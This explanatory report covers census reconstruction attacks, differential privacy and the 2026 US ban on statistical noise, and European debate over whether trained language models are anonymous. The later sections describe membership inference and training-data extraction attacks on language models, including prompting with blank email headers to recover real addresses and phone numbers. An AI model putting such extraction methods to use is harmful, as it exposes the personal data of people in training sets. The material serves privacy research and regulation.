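*Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata from Published Statistics* (Dick, Dwork and colleagues, 2022) takes a different approach to the problem of many solutions. Its program starts with a random set of records and adjusts it step by step until its statistics come close to the published ones. It repeats this from many starting points, then ranks each record by how often it appears. A record that appears often is more likely to be real, like the age of 30 in the example of the three males, which appears in all 31 solutions.

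The researchers measured success by taking the top records in the ranking and counting how many were in the true data. For comparison, they drew records from the populations of the whole country, the state, the county, the census tract (a group of blocks) and the block itself. Starting from random records, the program beat every comparison except the block-level one. When it started from the comparison data, it beat the block-level one too. It must therefore have extracted something from the statistics beyond what the local population looks like. The program ran on an ordinary desktop computer, which weakens the argument that nobody would devote the resources to such a reconstruction.

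The test used artificial census records that the Bureau had released while developing its new protections, and data from another Bureau survey, so it exposed no real answers from the 2010 census. The method ranks the records but does not prove that any of them is correct or attach names to them. Dick and colleagues say that re-identification is a separate problem. The Bureau welcomed their paper in *Database Reconstruction Does Compromise Confidentiality* (2023). Domingo-Ferrer, Muralidhar and others replied in *An Examination of the Alleged Privacy Threats of Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction* (2023) that, in their own tests, the ranking could not guide an attacker towards identifying people or learning their attributes. This is probably partly because the records that appear most often describe common kinds of people, who are the hardest to tell apart. For the census itself, proof that a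 block has only one solution is stronger evidence than a ranking, because it also covers the people who stand out.

### Tables as a risk and tables as an exemption

The Bureau treated its tables as a possible breach of confidentiality because the law it operates under covers anything it publishes, in any form. European regulators could reach a similar conclusion, since the EDPB's test also applies to aggregate statistics. *Differential privacy and noisy confidentiality concepts for European population statistics* (2020) describes reconstruction as the first step of an attack that would end in a personal data breach under the GDPR. It stresses that the second step, matching a record to a person, can fail even when reconstruction succeeds.

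Many privacy laws exclude aggregate tables as a class. California's law, for example, excludes aggregate consumer information without requiring a business to attempt a reconstruction first. A retailer could hold customer tables as detailed as the Census Bureau's block tables and never check whether any cell contains only one person. Researchers could test the census tables because anyone can download them, but when one company sells its tables to another, outsiders may not know the tables exist.

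## Random noise in the 2020 US census and the 2026 ban on it

After the Census Bureau rebuilt individual records from its 2010 tables, it protected the 2020 tables by adding random errors to them. It set the size of the errors using differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's record can change what an agency publishes. In June 2026 the Department of Commerce, which oversees the Bureau, banned this method and every other kind of random noise.

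### How differential privacy works

Cynthia Dwork and three other computer scientists introduced the definition in 2006. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's record. Let A be the procedure that turns data into published figures, random errors included, and let S be any set of results it might produce. A is differentially private with parameter ε (epsilon) if, for every such pair and every S:

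Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S]

Changing one person's record can make a published result at most e^ε times as likely. At ε = 0, no one's record makes any difference, so the figures are useless as statistics. A larger ε allows smaller errors but gives weaker protection. The EDPB's comparison of results with and without one person's record doesn't put a number on how much they may differ.

Suppose an attacker knows that four residents of a block are Asian and wants to find out whether Maria, who also lives there, is a fifth. The true count is either 4 or 5. Before publishing it, the agency adds a random whole number. That number is zero half the time, +1 or −1 with probability 1/6 each, and +2 or −2 with probability 1/18 each, with each step further from zero a third as likely as the one before. Here e^ε is 3, so ε is about 1.1.

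| Published count | Probability if Maria is Asian | Probability if she is not | Attacker's belief that she is, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 25% |
| 5 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 75% |
| 6 | 1/6 | 1/18 | 75% |

Whatever count the agency publishes, the attacker's odds change by a factor of three at most, so an attacker who was 10% sure of a guess could become at most 25% sure.

Each additional table about the same people gives the attacker more information, and the ε values add up. If the agency published a second count with fresh noise at the same ε, the odds could change by a factor of nine, which would raise the attacker's confidence from 50% to 90%. An agency therefore sets a total ε, called a privacy budget, and divides it among everything it plans to publish.

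### How the Bureau spent its budget

The Bureau's program, the TopDown algorithm, added noise to counts at six geographic levels. It then adjusted the noisy counts, working down from the nation, so that none was negative and the figures for smaller areas added up to those for larger ones. *A Sieve-Accelerated Quadrature Method for Exact Privacy Accounting* (2026) explains that the amount of noise varied by question and by level, and that the Bureau tracked privacy loss using a variant of differential privacy called zero-concentrated differential privacy. Under that variant, the privacy-loss budget for data about people in the 2020 redistricting tables was 2.56.

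| Level | Share of the budget for people |
|---|---|
| Nation | 2.5% |
| State | 35.1% |
| County | 10.9% |
| Tract | 16.8% |
| Block group | 30.6% |
| Block | 4.0% |

The national count received an even smaller share than the block counts, but an error of a few people makes no practical difference at that scale. Block counts were the least accurate relative to their size because most blocks have few residents. When mapmakers combine many blocks into one voting district, the errors partly cancel out.

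Converted into the usual measure, the official epsilon was 17.14 for people and 2.47 for housing units, or 19.61 in total. At 17.14, e^ε is about 28 million, so the guarantee alone would allow an attacker's suspicion to rise from one in a million to about 97%. This worst case assumes an attacker who could exploit every table perfectly, and real attackers would do much less well. Abowd and colleagues found that the 2020 system withstood the kind of reconstruction that had worked on the 2010 tables. That test is better evidence of protection than the official epsilon, which is too high to be very reassuring by itself.

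The Bureau left some figures exact, including each state's total population, which determines its seats in Congress. It also published exact counts for each block of housing units and of prisons, student dormitories and similar facilities. The guarantee does not cover these figures.

### The cost for small places and minority groups

The noise was not scaled to the size of the place, so an error of five people hardly matters in a town of 5,000 but is half the population of a block of ten. The Bureau warned users in 2021 that some blocks would appear to contain children living without adults, or more occupied homes than people, and advised them to combine blocks. Counts of small minority groups have the same problem even in larger places, because each group has its own noisy count.

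Early critics focused on redistricting. Christopher Kenny and colleagues examined test data the Bureau released in April 2021 with an epsilon of 12.2. They found that the system tended to undercount racially and politically mixed areas, and argued that states could not use such data to draw districts of equal population. The adjustments the Bureau made after adding noise probably caused much of this bias, because removing negative counts meant raising some small counts and lowering other counts to compensate. In June 2021 the Bureau raised epsilon to 19.61 to make the figures more accurate. Alabama's lawsuit ended without a ruling against the system, and states drew their districts with the noisy data.

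Kenny and colleagues reached a milder conclusion in 2024, when they compared the final system with the swapping used in earlier censuses. The raw noisy counts were too inaccurate to use, especially for Hispanic and multiracial people, but TopDown's adjustments made them about as accurate as swapped counts. The errors from both methods were generally no greater than the census's other errors, though they could be substantial in places with few people. The switch to the 2020 system therefore reduced accuracy less than its critics had suggested. Users of the 2010 data could not work out how much error swapping had added, because the Bureau had kept its swapping rates secret.

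*A Sieve-Accelerated Quadrature Method* describes earlier work showing that the Census Bureau could have used less noise for nearly the same protection, although the calculations needed too much computation to be practical.

### The order of June 2026

The Department of Commerce's order, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) (DAO 216-26), applies to the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. It took effect on 4 June, without public comment. Georgetown CCF's *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) says that, as far as its authors know, no department has overridden its statistical agencies' expertise in this way before.

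The order defines three kinds of protection and ranks them. Coarsening, the preferred method, means publishing less detail, for example by rounding, grouping or giving ranges. Suppression means withholding values, and the agencies may use it only when the law prohibits coarsening or when coarsening would largely destroy a product's accuracy or usefulness. Noise infusion means adding random values to some entries in a dataset, and the agencies may not use it.

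Under the order, the department's "primary objective" is to give the public accurate and objective information. The order also commits the department to balancing accuracy with confidentiality, and states that it does not override any statute. Title 13, the census law, still forbids the Bureau to publish anything that identifies a person, so the Bureau has to withhold figures when coarsening them would not prevent identification.

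In August the Census Bureau's acting director, George Cook, explained how the Bureau would apply the ban. According to the Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy*, noise includes record swapping and synthetic data (artificial records made to resemble real ones). The ban therefore covers the main protections for both the 2010 and 2020 censuses.

The ban has several exceptions. The Bureau's staff may still use noise in a conference presentation or working paper if they add a disclaimer that the views are their own. Files that already contain noise remain in use. *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (Hart, 2026), an account of a public session with the Bureau's leaders on 2 August, reports that synthetic data also remain available for filling in missing answers and testing code. The Bureau may also round numbers up or down at random, with approval for each product, but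 not for the 2030 census.

| Product | Effect of the order |
|---|---|
| 2030 census | The Bureau must redesign its protections; it plans to release test tables in mid-2027 |
| American Community Survey | Gradual change, complete by 2029 |
| County Business Patterns, which counts local employers and jobs | The Bureau is looking for alternatives to noise |
| Job statistics built on state unemployment insurance records | Noise continues while agreements with about 12 states require it |
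| Quarterly Financial Report | Returns to suppression |
| Most other economic indicators | Little or no change, since suppression already protects them |

For the 2030 census, a Census Bureau working group compared ten methods of protecting privacy, including suppression, rounding and swapping, against seven principles, among them transparency and the ability to track risk as publications accumulate. The group chose noise with a formal privacy guarantee for block populations, according to the Bureau's *Announcing the 2030 Census Disclosure Avoidance Research Program*. That page now carries a notice that the plan is out of date.

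*How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (Jarosz, Lee and Dick, 2026) reports that officials at the August session said the last redistricting file without noise dated from 1980. That file had less detail on race, no separate count of people old enough to vote, and block figures for only some areas. Abowd, who led the adoption of differential privacy, told NPR that he expects coarsening to remove so much detail that most mapmakers would find the 2030 data unusable (Connecticut Public, *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*, 2026).

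### The delayed survey and the argument over accuracy

The American Community Survey is the main source of local figures on subjects such as education, work and housing costs. On 4 August the Bureau postponed the survey's one-year estimates for 2025 while it looked for a way to publish them that complied with the order, and it gave no new date. A month later the Census Project (2026), a coalition of data users, wrote to the Commerce Secretary urging him to resolve the problem. The signatories included the American Statistical Association and the Population Association of America.

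The Bureau released the estimates on 29 October (Census Bureau, *Updates*, 2026). They cover places with at least 65,000 people, with simpler tables for places of at least 20,000. The five-year estimates will be a harder test because they describe much smaller areas. On 4 December the Census Bureau (2026) said it was working towards releasing them in January 2027. They usually appear in December, but the previous edition also came out in late January, so the date is weak evidence of further disruption. In the new edition, the data for four of the five years will use the old protections and the data for the fifth will use the new ones. The edition for 2029 will be the first entirely without noise.

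Supporters of the order argue that noise produces a precise-looking number that is wrong by an unknown amount, while people can see when a table is coarse or a cell is empty. Cook described the order as a "fairly blunt statement" that the Bureau will publish more or less what it collects. A Commerce spokesperson told NPR that "indiscriminate" noise had undermined confidence in the department's figures, but did not reply when asked for examples.

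That is a reasonable case for explaining protections better, but a weaker one for expecting more accurate data, as the Association of Public Data Users objects in *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026). Rounding also changes numbers. If true counts are equally likely to end in any digit, rounding to the nearest five produces an average error of 1.2, while the noise in Maria's example produces an average error of 0.75. The noisy counts will be wrong by three or more about once in 18 counts, while rounding to the nearest five is never wrong by more than two. But rounding errors can all go the same way. If 50 blocks each have two Asian residents, rounding turns every count into zero, while the noisy counts would usually add up to between about 83 and 117, compared with a true total of 100. The Bureau could publish a separate total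 for the town, but that would not help anyone who needed to combine the blocks differently.

Rural areas have the most to lose. According to APDU, 33 counties in Kansas have fewer than 4,000 residents. Quinterno's *Federal Policy Will Limit the Public Data Available to NC Communities* notes that 59% of North Carolina's incorporated municipalities have no more than 2,500 residents. Researchers can apply to use confidential records in secure federal centres, but a small county may have nobody with the time or training to do so.

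Accounts of the August session differ on how much data will disappear. Hart reports that the Bureau will not discontinue any product. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026), relying on audience members' notes, reports that officials confirmed they would withdraw entire data sets. Both may be true if a product survives with fewer tables. Jarosz and colleagues also point to leaked plans for 2030 that cite the order as a reason to stop asking about race, ethnicity and sexual orientation. Dropping questions would leave no answers to expose, but it would also remove the figures people use to detect racial discrimination in voting districts.

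In a separate challenge to the 2020 census, America First Legal, a conservative law group, sued in Florida in September 2025 on behalf of two Republican youth organisations and their presidents. They challenged differential privacy and the Bureau's estimates of people living in places such as dormitories. The court dismissed the case in February 2026 because the plaintiffs had sued too late, and dismissed a new complaint on 7 July because they lacked standing, according to Loyola Law School's *Univ. of S. Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick*. The plaintiffs then appealed to the Supreme Court, which docketed the case in August.

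The appeal is unlikely to settle much about noise. NPR reported that the refiled case was about the other technique, and the state totals that determine seats in Congress never contained noise. The Commerce Department, the defendant, asked the court in March to dismiss the complaint, less than three months before it banned noise in future products.

### Can coarsening and suppression stop a reconstruction?

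Abowd and colleagues also concluded that the available alternatives for protecting the 2020 census would either fail to protect people or damage the figures too much for their main legal use, drawing voting districts. An invented county with three towns shows why it is difficult to protect people and keep the figures usable. The table gives the number of Asian residents under different rules.

| What the agency publishes | Town A | Town B | Town C | County |
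|---|---|---|---|---|
| True counts | 31 | 14 | 2 | 47 |
| Counts below 5 withheld | 31 | 14 | Withheld | 47 |
| A second count withheld as well | 31 | Withheld | Withheld | 47 |
| All counts rounded to the nearest 5 | 30 | 15 | 0 | 45 |

Withholding only the smallest count doesn't hide it, because readers can subtract the other counts from the total (47 − 31 − 14 = 2). The agency must also withhold a harmless count, here Town B's, and then check that no other table reveals it. *It does what it says on the tin* (2026) describes advice that staff check every possible combination of published tables for such subtractions, and calls this very tedious when there are many tables, as with a census.

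The same paper recommends rounding all counts to multiples of the disclosure limit, so that subtracting one table from another no longer gives the true difference. This is better, but an attacker can still use overlapping tables to narrow the range. Town C's rounded count of 0 means that it has no more than two Asian residents. Suppose another table combines Town C with a village where the attacker knows that exactly one Asian person lives, and the rounded total is 5. The true total must be at least three, so Town C has exactly two. Each rounded number sets an upper and a lower limit on the true count, and the software that solved the 2010 equations can also use these limits.

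Coarsening can still protect people if the agency coarsens enough, for example by publishing no tables for single blocks. But it is hard to know how much is enough, because rounding and suppression have no equivalent of epsilon to add up as more tables are published. Rounding at random does not solve this. If the agency always leaves a count of 5 unchanged but sometimes rounds a 4 down to 0, a published 0 rules out a true count of 5, which no finite epsilon allows.

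### Swapping and small changes in England and Wales

The Office for National Statistics (ONS) used milder noise for the 2021 census of England and Wales. It swapped the records of unusual households with those of similar ones, usually nearby. It also made small changes to some counts, such as turning a four into a three or a five. These changes affected about 14% of the cells in a typical table.

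To make the changes consistent, the ONS gave each record a random number. For each cell in a table, a program adds up the random numbers of the records counted there and uses the sum to look up how much to change the count. The count for the same group of people always changes by the same amount, so an attacker cannot remove the noise by requesting the table many times and averaging the results. The drawback is that a table's cells may not add up exactly to its total.

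The ONS could therefore offer detailed tables, including ones that users design themselves, without setting a formal epsilon. An attacker can no longer treat every count as an exact equation, which should make reconstruction harder than it was with the swapped American tables of 2010, though how much harder is uncertain. *Big data, differential privacy, and national statistical organisations* (2026) describes sophisticated attacks on typical official publications as very difficult, but also notes that little research has measured the risk outside the United States. Under the Bureau's reading of the Commerce order, both British techniques would be illegal noise in an American census table.

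### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

American residents must answer the census by law, and Title 13 guarantees them confidentiality but doesn't specify how small the risk of identification must be. For the 2020 census, a committee of Bureau executives decided this. They published epsilon and raised it after users complained about accuracy. Michael Hawes, a Bureau statistician, told the August session that balancing confidentiality and accuracy is "inherently a policy decision", not a technical one. Hart agrees, and argues that the Bureau had presented its choice of epsilon as a technical matter when it was a decision about acceptable risk.

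That is a good argument for having accountable officials set the level of risk, but the Commerce order does not set one. It puts accuracy first and prohibits a set of methods, and several people in the audience objected that the Bureau's experts should choose the methods. According to Jarosz and colleagues, the Bureau will now assess risk case by case. Hart writes that the Bureau has not yet said what method will replace its formal privacy accounting. Readers of the 2020 tables could look up epsilon and argue that 19.61 was too high or too low, but as of December 2026 there is no comparable figure for the tables that will replace them.

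The test release planned for 2027 may restore some of that scrutiny. It will include a simulated version of the confidential census file, so outside researchers can attack the proposed tables and check their results against the simulated answers. In the 2010 experiment, only the Bureau could make that check.

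## Trained models and synthetic data released as anonymous

A trained model, like a census table, is calculated from many people's records, but nobody can read it the way they can read a table. It consists of numbers called parameters, often billions of them, which a training program adjusts until the model predicts its training data well. A developer can delete the records, keep the parameters and call them anonymous. If that claim is correct, the model falls outside data protection law, at least until somebody applies it to a person.

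### Hamburg's view and the EDPB's

In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) published a discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*. The paper concludes that language models store no personal data, so people can demand access or erasure only for a chatbot's inputs and outputs, not for the model itself.

The main argument concerns tokens, the fragments into which software cuts text before training. The name Mia Müller becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The model stores no sentence about her, only parameters that make "ller" likely to follow "Mü" in some contexts. The codes that the Court of Justice has treated as personal data, such as IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers, pointed to a particular person or thing. According to HmbBfDI, neither tokens nor the relationships between them do this. It adds that Denmark's regulator had already compared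 a model to a statistical report in 2023.

By this argument, a medical record would also be anonymous, because the individual letters in it do not point to anyone. Anonymity depends on whether someone can get the information back. If a model reproduces a long and distinctive passage from its training data, the passage must be encoded in the parameters. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) quotes Cooper and Grimmelmann's reason, which is that "there is nowhere else it could be".

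Hamburg's second argument is better. Under *Breyer*, a means of identification does not count if it is illegal or takes disproportionate effort, and HmbBfDI thinks that attacks on language models may be both. They require expertise, and an attacker needs the training data, which developers rarely publish, to check whether a fact in the model's output comes from those data or is made up. Several researchers have since tested how much effort an attack takes.

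In December 2024, after the Irish regulator requested a common European position, the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) rejected any general rule that models are anonymous. A model built to imitate a particular person's voice, for example, is plainly not anonymous. Other models may still have personal data "absorbed" in their parameters, even if their developers never intended them to reveal it, so regulators must examine each model separately.

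A model is anonymous under the opinion only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data directly from its parameters or obtain such data by querying it, on purpose or by accident. This must hold for every person in the training data, taking into account all the means reasonably likely to be used. Direct extraction matters because a filter on a chatbot's answers does not stop someone who has downloaded the parameters. A public model may therefore need tougher testing than one that only a company's employees can use.

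### When the training was unlawful

HmbBfDI considers a developer responsible for training a model on data it had no right to use, but does not think the violation makes it unlawful for another company to use the model. The EDPB agrees only if the model really is anonymous, in which case the GDPR does not apply to running it and the unlawful training should not affect its later use.

If the model still contains personal data, the developer's continued use of it may be unlawful too, depending on the case. A different company that runs the model must show that it made appropriate checks, for example on where the data came from and whether a court or regulator had already found a violation. In every case the regulator can act against the training itself. It can fine the developer or order it to delete the dataset or, if that is proportionate, the model. A developer with doubtful training data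 therefore has a strong reason to claim that its model is anonymous.

Two other German regulators have taken positions closer to the EDPB's. Baden-Württemberg's regulator said in October 2024 that the numbers used to encode data may identify a person, and that providers must assess whether outsiders can obtain personal data from a system's output, according to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*. The federal commissioner, BfDI (2025), opened a consultation on AI models by stating that they can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word.

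Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises many of the largest technology companies. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes how it reviewed AI products before their launch between 2021 and 2025. These reviews let the Commission influence a product's design early, but companies take part voluntarily, and advice on a product is not a ruling that the model inside it is anonymous.

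### Was this person's record in the data?

The oldest kind of attack on a model, membership inference, comes from genetics. Researchers used to publish how common each genetic variant was in a pool of DNA from many people. In 2008 Nils Homer and colleagues showed that someone with a person's DNA profile could work out whether that person was in the pool. If 30% of the population carries a variant and 31% of the pool does, a carrier is slightly more likely than a non-carrier to be in the pool. One variant reveals almost nothing, but a profile covers many thousands, and the small differences add up. Many pools came from patients who all had the same disease, so membership could reveal a diagnosis. The US National Institutes of Health responded by restricting access to such figures.

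In 2018 Apostolos Pyrgelis and colleagues did something similar with counts of how many people were at each place at each time. They trained a program to distinguish counts that included a target's movements from counts that left them out. Its success depended on the size of the group, the period covered and what the attacker already knew. Adding noise reduced the risk but made the counts much less useful.

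An attacker can test whether a record was used to train a model by checking how well the model predicts it, since models tend to predict their training data a little better than similar data they were not trained on. In the strongest attacks, the attacker also trains reference models, some with the record and some without, and checks which group the target model resembles. This is close to the EDPB's comparison of results with and without one person's record.

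As in the search for Hacker News accounts, false alarms matter more when there are few people to find. Suppose an attacker tests 100,000 people, of whom 1% were in the data. The attack correctly flags 10% of those members and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. That makes 100 correct flags and 99 false alarms, so only about half of the people flagged were in the data. The table shows how much this fraction depends on the share of candidates who were in the data.

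| Share of candidates in the data | Members flagged | Others flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 50 | 99% |
| 1% | 100 | 99 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 100 | 9% |

Researchers usually test attacks on equal numbers of members and non-members, as in the first row. But even in the second row, the attacker's suspicion about a flagged person rises from 1% to 50%, and an insurer might act on that. The EDPB's draft guidelines set no threshold. An attack can count even if it succeeds against only one person, but not if the attacker has no way to tell which result is correct.

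### Membership tests on large language models

*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough attempt so far. The researchers trained more than 4,000 language models, each with up to a billion parameters, as reference models for the attack. They measured how often the attack ranked a random member of the training data above a random non-member, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Under normal training conditions, the score never reached 0.7. When a model was trained on the same data ten times instead of once, the score rose to about 0.8.

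Of the 1,000 texts the attack ranked as most likely to be in the training data, 713 were. But half of all the candidate texts were in the training data. If only 1% had been, only about 2% of the texts identified by evidence of the same strength would have been in the training data.

Several attacks that need less computation had better reported results, but many of the tests behind those results were flawed. A popular test used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after 2023 as non-members. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple word-counting program that other researchers built, which had no access to the language model. By learning to recognise older articles, the program caught 94.7% of the members with 5% false alarms, far more than the best attack proposed on that test.

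Wang and colleagues ran a fairer test on copies of models that developers had saved partway through training. The developers had shuffled the data, so texts used shortly before the save and texts not yet used are of the same kind. On one family of models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, none of six published attacks had an overall score significantly better than chance.

*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 attacks on models with up to 32 billion parameters and got a less negative result. The best average score was 0.68. One of the simplest attacks was among those that reached this score. It compares how well the model predicts a text with how well ordinary compression software shrinks it. This attack scored only 0.59 on the general text from the first stage of training, but 0.78 on data from the middle stage, mainly because curated maths problems are easy to detect.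 Larger models were more exposed up to 13 billion parameters, with little further change at 32 billion.

The two teams disagree about what counts as a fair non-member. Shi and colleagues discarded candidates that overlapped too much with the training data. Wang and colleagues warn that filtering only one group makes it differ from the other, which is the flaw they set out to avoid. After filtering, Shi's team matched the groups on vocabulary and confirmed that a word-counting program could not tell them apart. This is a reasonable safeguard, but it would miss subtler differences.

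Leaving near-copies in also causes a problem, because a supposed non-member may be almost identical to something the model did see. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) describes exact membership as a blurred target for this reason, and notes that a paraphrase can preserve sensitive information without matching the original text. Data protection law is concerned with the information, so a test for one exact wording may miss information that matters to the person.

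These weak results are fairly reassuring for somebody whose words appear once in a huge collection of web pages. They provide little evidence about a small model that a hospital trains repeatedly on its own patients' data, because repetition raised the score in the experiments by Hayes and colleagues.

### Getting the text out again

Membership inference tests whether a record the attacker already has was in the training data. Extraction gets information out of the model, which is a more direct threat to privacy. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) distinguish extraction from memorisation in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*. A model has memorised a passage if it gives the passage a higher probability than it would give comparable text it was not trained on. The passage is extractable only if the model will also produce it within a realistic number of attempts.

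Researchers can mistake a model's good guesses for memory if they don't also test it on text it wasn't trained on. Cooper and colleagues gave a model the beginnings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and had it continue them. It produced the next ten tokens exactly for 7.54% of the passages. For passages from articles written after the training ended, the rate was about 1.8%, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extraction could be guesswork. When the test required 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% for the training passages and no more than 0.04% for the later ones.

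A low average can hide large differences between texts. The same team found that Llama 3.1 70B, a model anyone can download, had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* but practically nothing of another thriller in its training data. Only 12.3% of the book could be extracted word for word within 100,000 attempts. Some of the other memorised passages were so improbable that producing one would take longer than the age of the universe, even at a thousand attempts a second. But someone who has the parameters and already suspects what a passage contains can calculate its probability without generating it.

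Unlike novels, most personal details are not widely copied or quoted. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) tested whether a model with 6.9 billion parameters could reproduce 483 real email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses from its training data. Given the text before each one, the model completed 13.6% of them exactly, including about 20% of the email addresses and 3% to 5% of the phone numbers. The model may have guessed some of the email addresses from a name in the preceding text, but guessing is a less likely explanation for the phone numbers.

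Models trained further on a small private collection can reveal much more. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) reports that two small models, given the right opening words, produced 33.5% and 44.8% of the phone numbers that appeared only once in such a collection. One model produced over 94% of the numbers that appeared five times.

These results weaken Hamburg's argument about effort. In *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), researchers prompted the model GPT-J-6B 5,000 times with only a blank email header. On average, the replies contained 374 different email addresses from its training data, and the method needed no expertise. The researchers did use the training data to confirm the addresses, as HmbBfDI had said an attacker must. In the phone number experiments, however, the model's confidence was a reliable sign that a number was real, which gives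 an attacker without the training data a partial substitute.

*Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports recovering two entire books, nearly word for word, from one of the four commercial models it tested. The rates above are not a reliable guide to how often current commercial models give out private phone numbers, because GPT-J-6B is several years old, the addresses came from the widely copied Enron emails, and many developers now filter personal details out before training. Even so, this evidence makes it hard to defend a rule that no language model stores personal data.

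A regulator cannot use a test of whether a text was in a model's training data in place of a test of whether the text can be extracted from the model, or the reverse. Hayes and colleagues tried to extract the 713 texts that their membership attack had correctly identified as training data. The easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

### Synthetic records

A developer might make synthetic data by fitting a model to a hospital's patient records and then having it generate invented patients. The model learns how age, sex, diagnosis and length of stay occur together in the records. No row it generates describes a real person, so vendors often market the result as anonymous. In its draft guidelines, the EDPB treats synthetic data much like AI models. Both represent correlations in the original data, and someone may be able to use those correlations to learn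 something new about a particular person.

Developers often check synthetic data by measuring how closely each invented record resembles the nearest real one, and they consider the file safe if few records are suspiciously close. This is a poor test because it can both raise false alarms and miss real disclosures. An exact match between an invented 40-year-old with high blood pressure and a real one would be a false alarm, because any reasonable model would have produced that record and nobody learns anything from it.

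Suppose the hospital had only one patient over 90 with a rare blood disease, a woman of 97. The synthetic file contains three patients aged 91 to 94 with the disease. None of them matches her, so the file passes the check for matching records. But if the model would have produced none of the three without her record, a neighbour who knows she was treated there could guess her diagnosis. Under the EDPB's comparison, that inference depends on her data.

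In 2022 Theresa Stadler and colleagues compared synthetic data made with and without a target's record. They found that people with unusual records often remained exposed and that it was hard to predict which ones. Some products test each new synthetic file and report whether it is too close to the real data, and every result reveals a little about the real data. Georgi Ganev and Emiliano De Cristofaro later used these tests repeatedly to recover at least 78% of the most unusual real records.

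### Training with a mathematical limit

Differential privacy, the limit that the Census Bureau used in 2020, also works for training models. The training program caps how much any one record can change the parameters at each step, then adds noise. The resulting limit, ε, applies to every membership attack, including ones not yet invented. Apart from a tiny allowance for failure, an attack can flag members at most e^ε times as often as non-members.

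The attack in the earlier example flagged 10% of members and 0.1% of others, a ratio of 100, which is possible only if ε is at least 4.6. At ε = 2, the ratio cannot exceed 7.4. With the same rate of false alarms, the attack would find at most seven of the 1,000 members and wrongly flag 99 other people. No more than 7% of the people it flagged would be members.

In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters, trained from the start with differential privacy at an ε of 2. Google's tests detected no memorisation, but the model performed about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. The guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, not to each person, so somebody who appears on hundreds of web pages gets much less protection.

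The same training can protect the people behind synthetic records. It would obscure the 97-year-old's contribution so much that the three invented patients would be at most a weak clue about her. A researcher using the file to study her disease would then find little reliable information there.

### What a regulator would need to see

The EDPB says a regulator should ask a developer for evidence including the sources of the training data, the personal details removed, the training method and the amount of data relative to the number of parameters. The developer should also report who tested the model against attacks, how, and with what results. None of this evidence is conclusive, and passing a test shows only that the model resists that particular attack. If the regulator cannot confirm from the documents that the protections worked, it may find that the developer has failed its duty to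 demonstrate compliance.

Extraction rates mean little unless the developer has run the same test on comparable text that the model never saw. Membership tests should use a realistic share of members and report the rate of false alarms. Results from both kinds of test should cover the most exposed people as well as the average. A developer can also plant invented records, such as random account numbers, in the training data, leave similar ones out, and check whether the model assigns higher probability to the planted ones. This comparison is clean, but it only measures the risk to records like those planted.

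Developers can do all this much more easily than outsiders can. Wang and colleagues could build their test only for models whose developers had published the training data, its order and copies of the model saved during training, which few developers publish. An outsider who downloads a model can sometimes disprove a claim of anonymity by extracting one real person's details, but failing to extract any does not prove the claim. Differential privacy partly avoids this problem because its guarantee is mathematically proven, but someone still has to inspect the code and check what the developer counted as one record.

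The regulator can demand the documents from any developer that trained on personal data. If the developer trained only on records that someone else had anonymised, the regulator would first have to show that those records, or the model, can still be traced to people.

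## Loan scoring with models built on anonymised records

A model can determine whether someone gets a loan even if it reveals nothing about the people whose records were used to build it. In an example from the EDPB, a bank uses a pattern in its old loan records to rate a new applicant as high risk. Those records can still count as anonymous.

### The calculation in numbers

Suppose the file contains 200 past borrowers who rented their homes and already had a car loan, and 40 of them (20%) defaulted. The bank earns €100 on each repaid loan and loses €500 on each default. On 100 loans to such people, it would earn €8,000 from the 80 who repay and lose €10,000 on the 20 who default, a net loss of €2,000. It breaks even when one borrower in six (16.7%) defaults, so it refuses applicants from any group with a higher default rate.

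| Whose record is missing | Defaults | Borrowers | Default rate | Result for the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 40 | 200 | 20.0% | Refusal |
| A borrower who defaulted | 39 | 199 | 19.6% | Refusal |
| A borrower who repaid | 40 | 199 | 20.1% | Refusal |
| The applicant's (there is none) | 40 | 200 | 20.0% | Refusal |

The group's rate doesn't depend on any single record, so it meets the No Inference criterion. The bank would also have to ensure that nobody could isolate a borrower's record or link it to another file.

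Even if the bank added random errors of up to three defaults to the count, the rate would lie between 18.5% and 21.5%, and the bank would still refuse the applicant. *You Still See Me* (2024) points out that privacy-preserving techniques can even help a model learn patterns that hold for new people. It argues that for some uses a model's accuracy may itself be an intrusion, however well the developer protects individual records.

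The bank's policy makes commercial sense, but if the pattern holds, 160 of the next 200 applicants it affects would have repaid.

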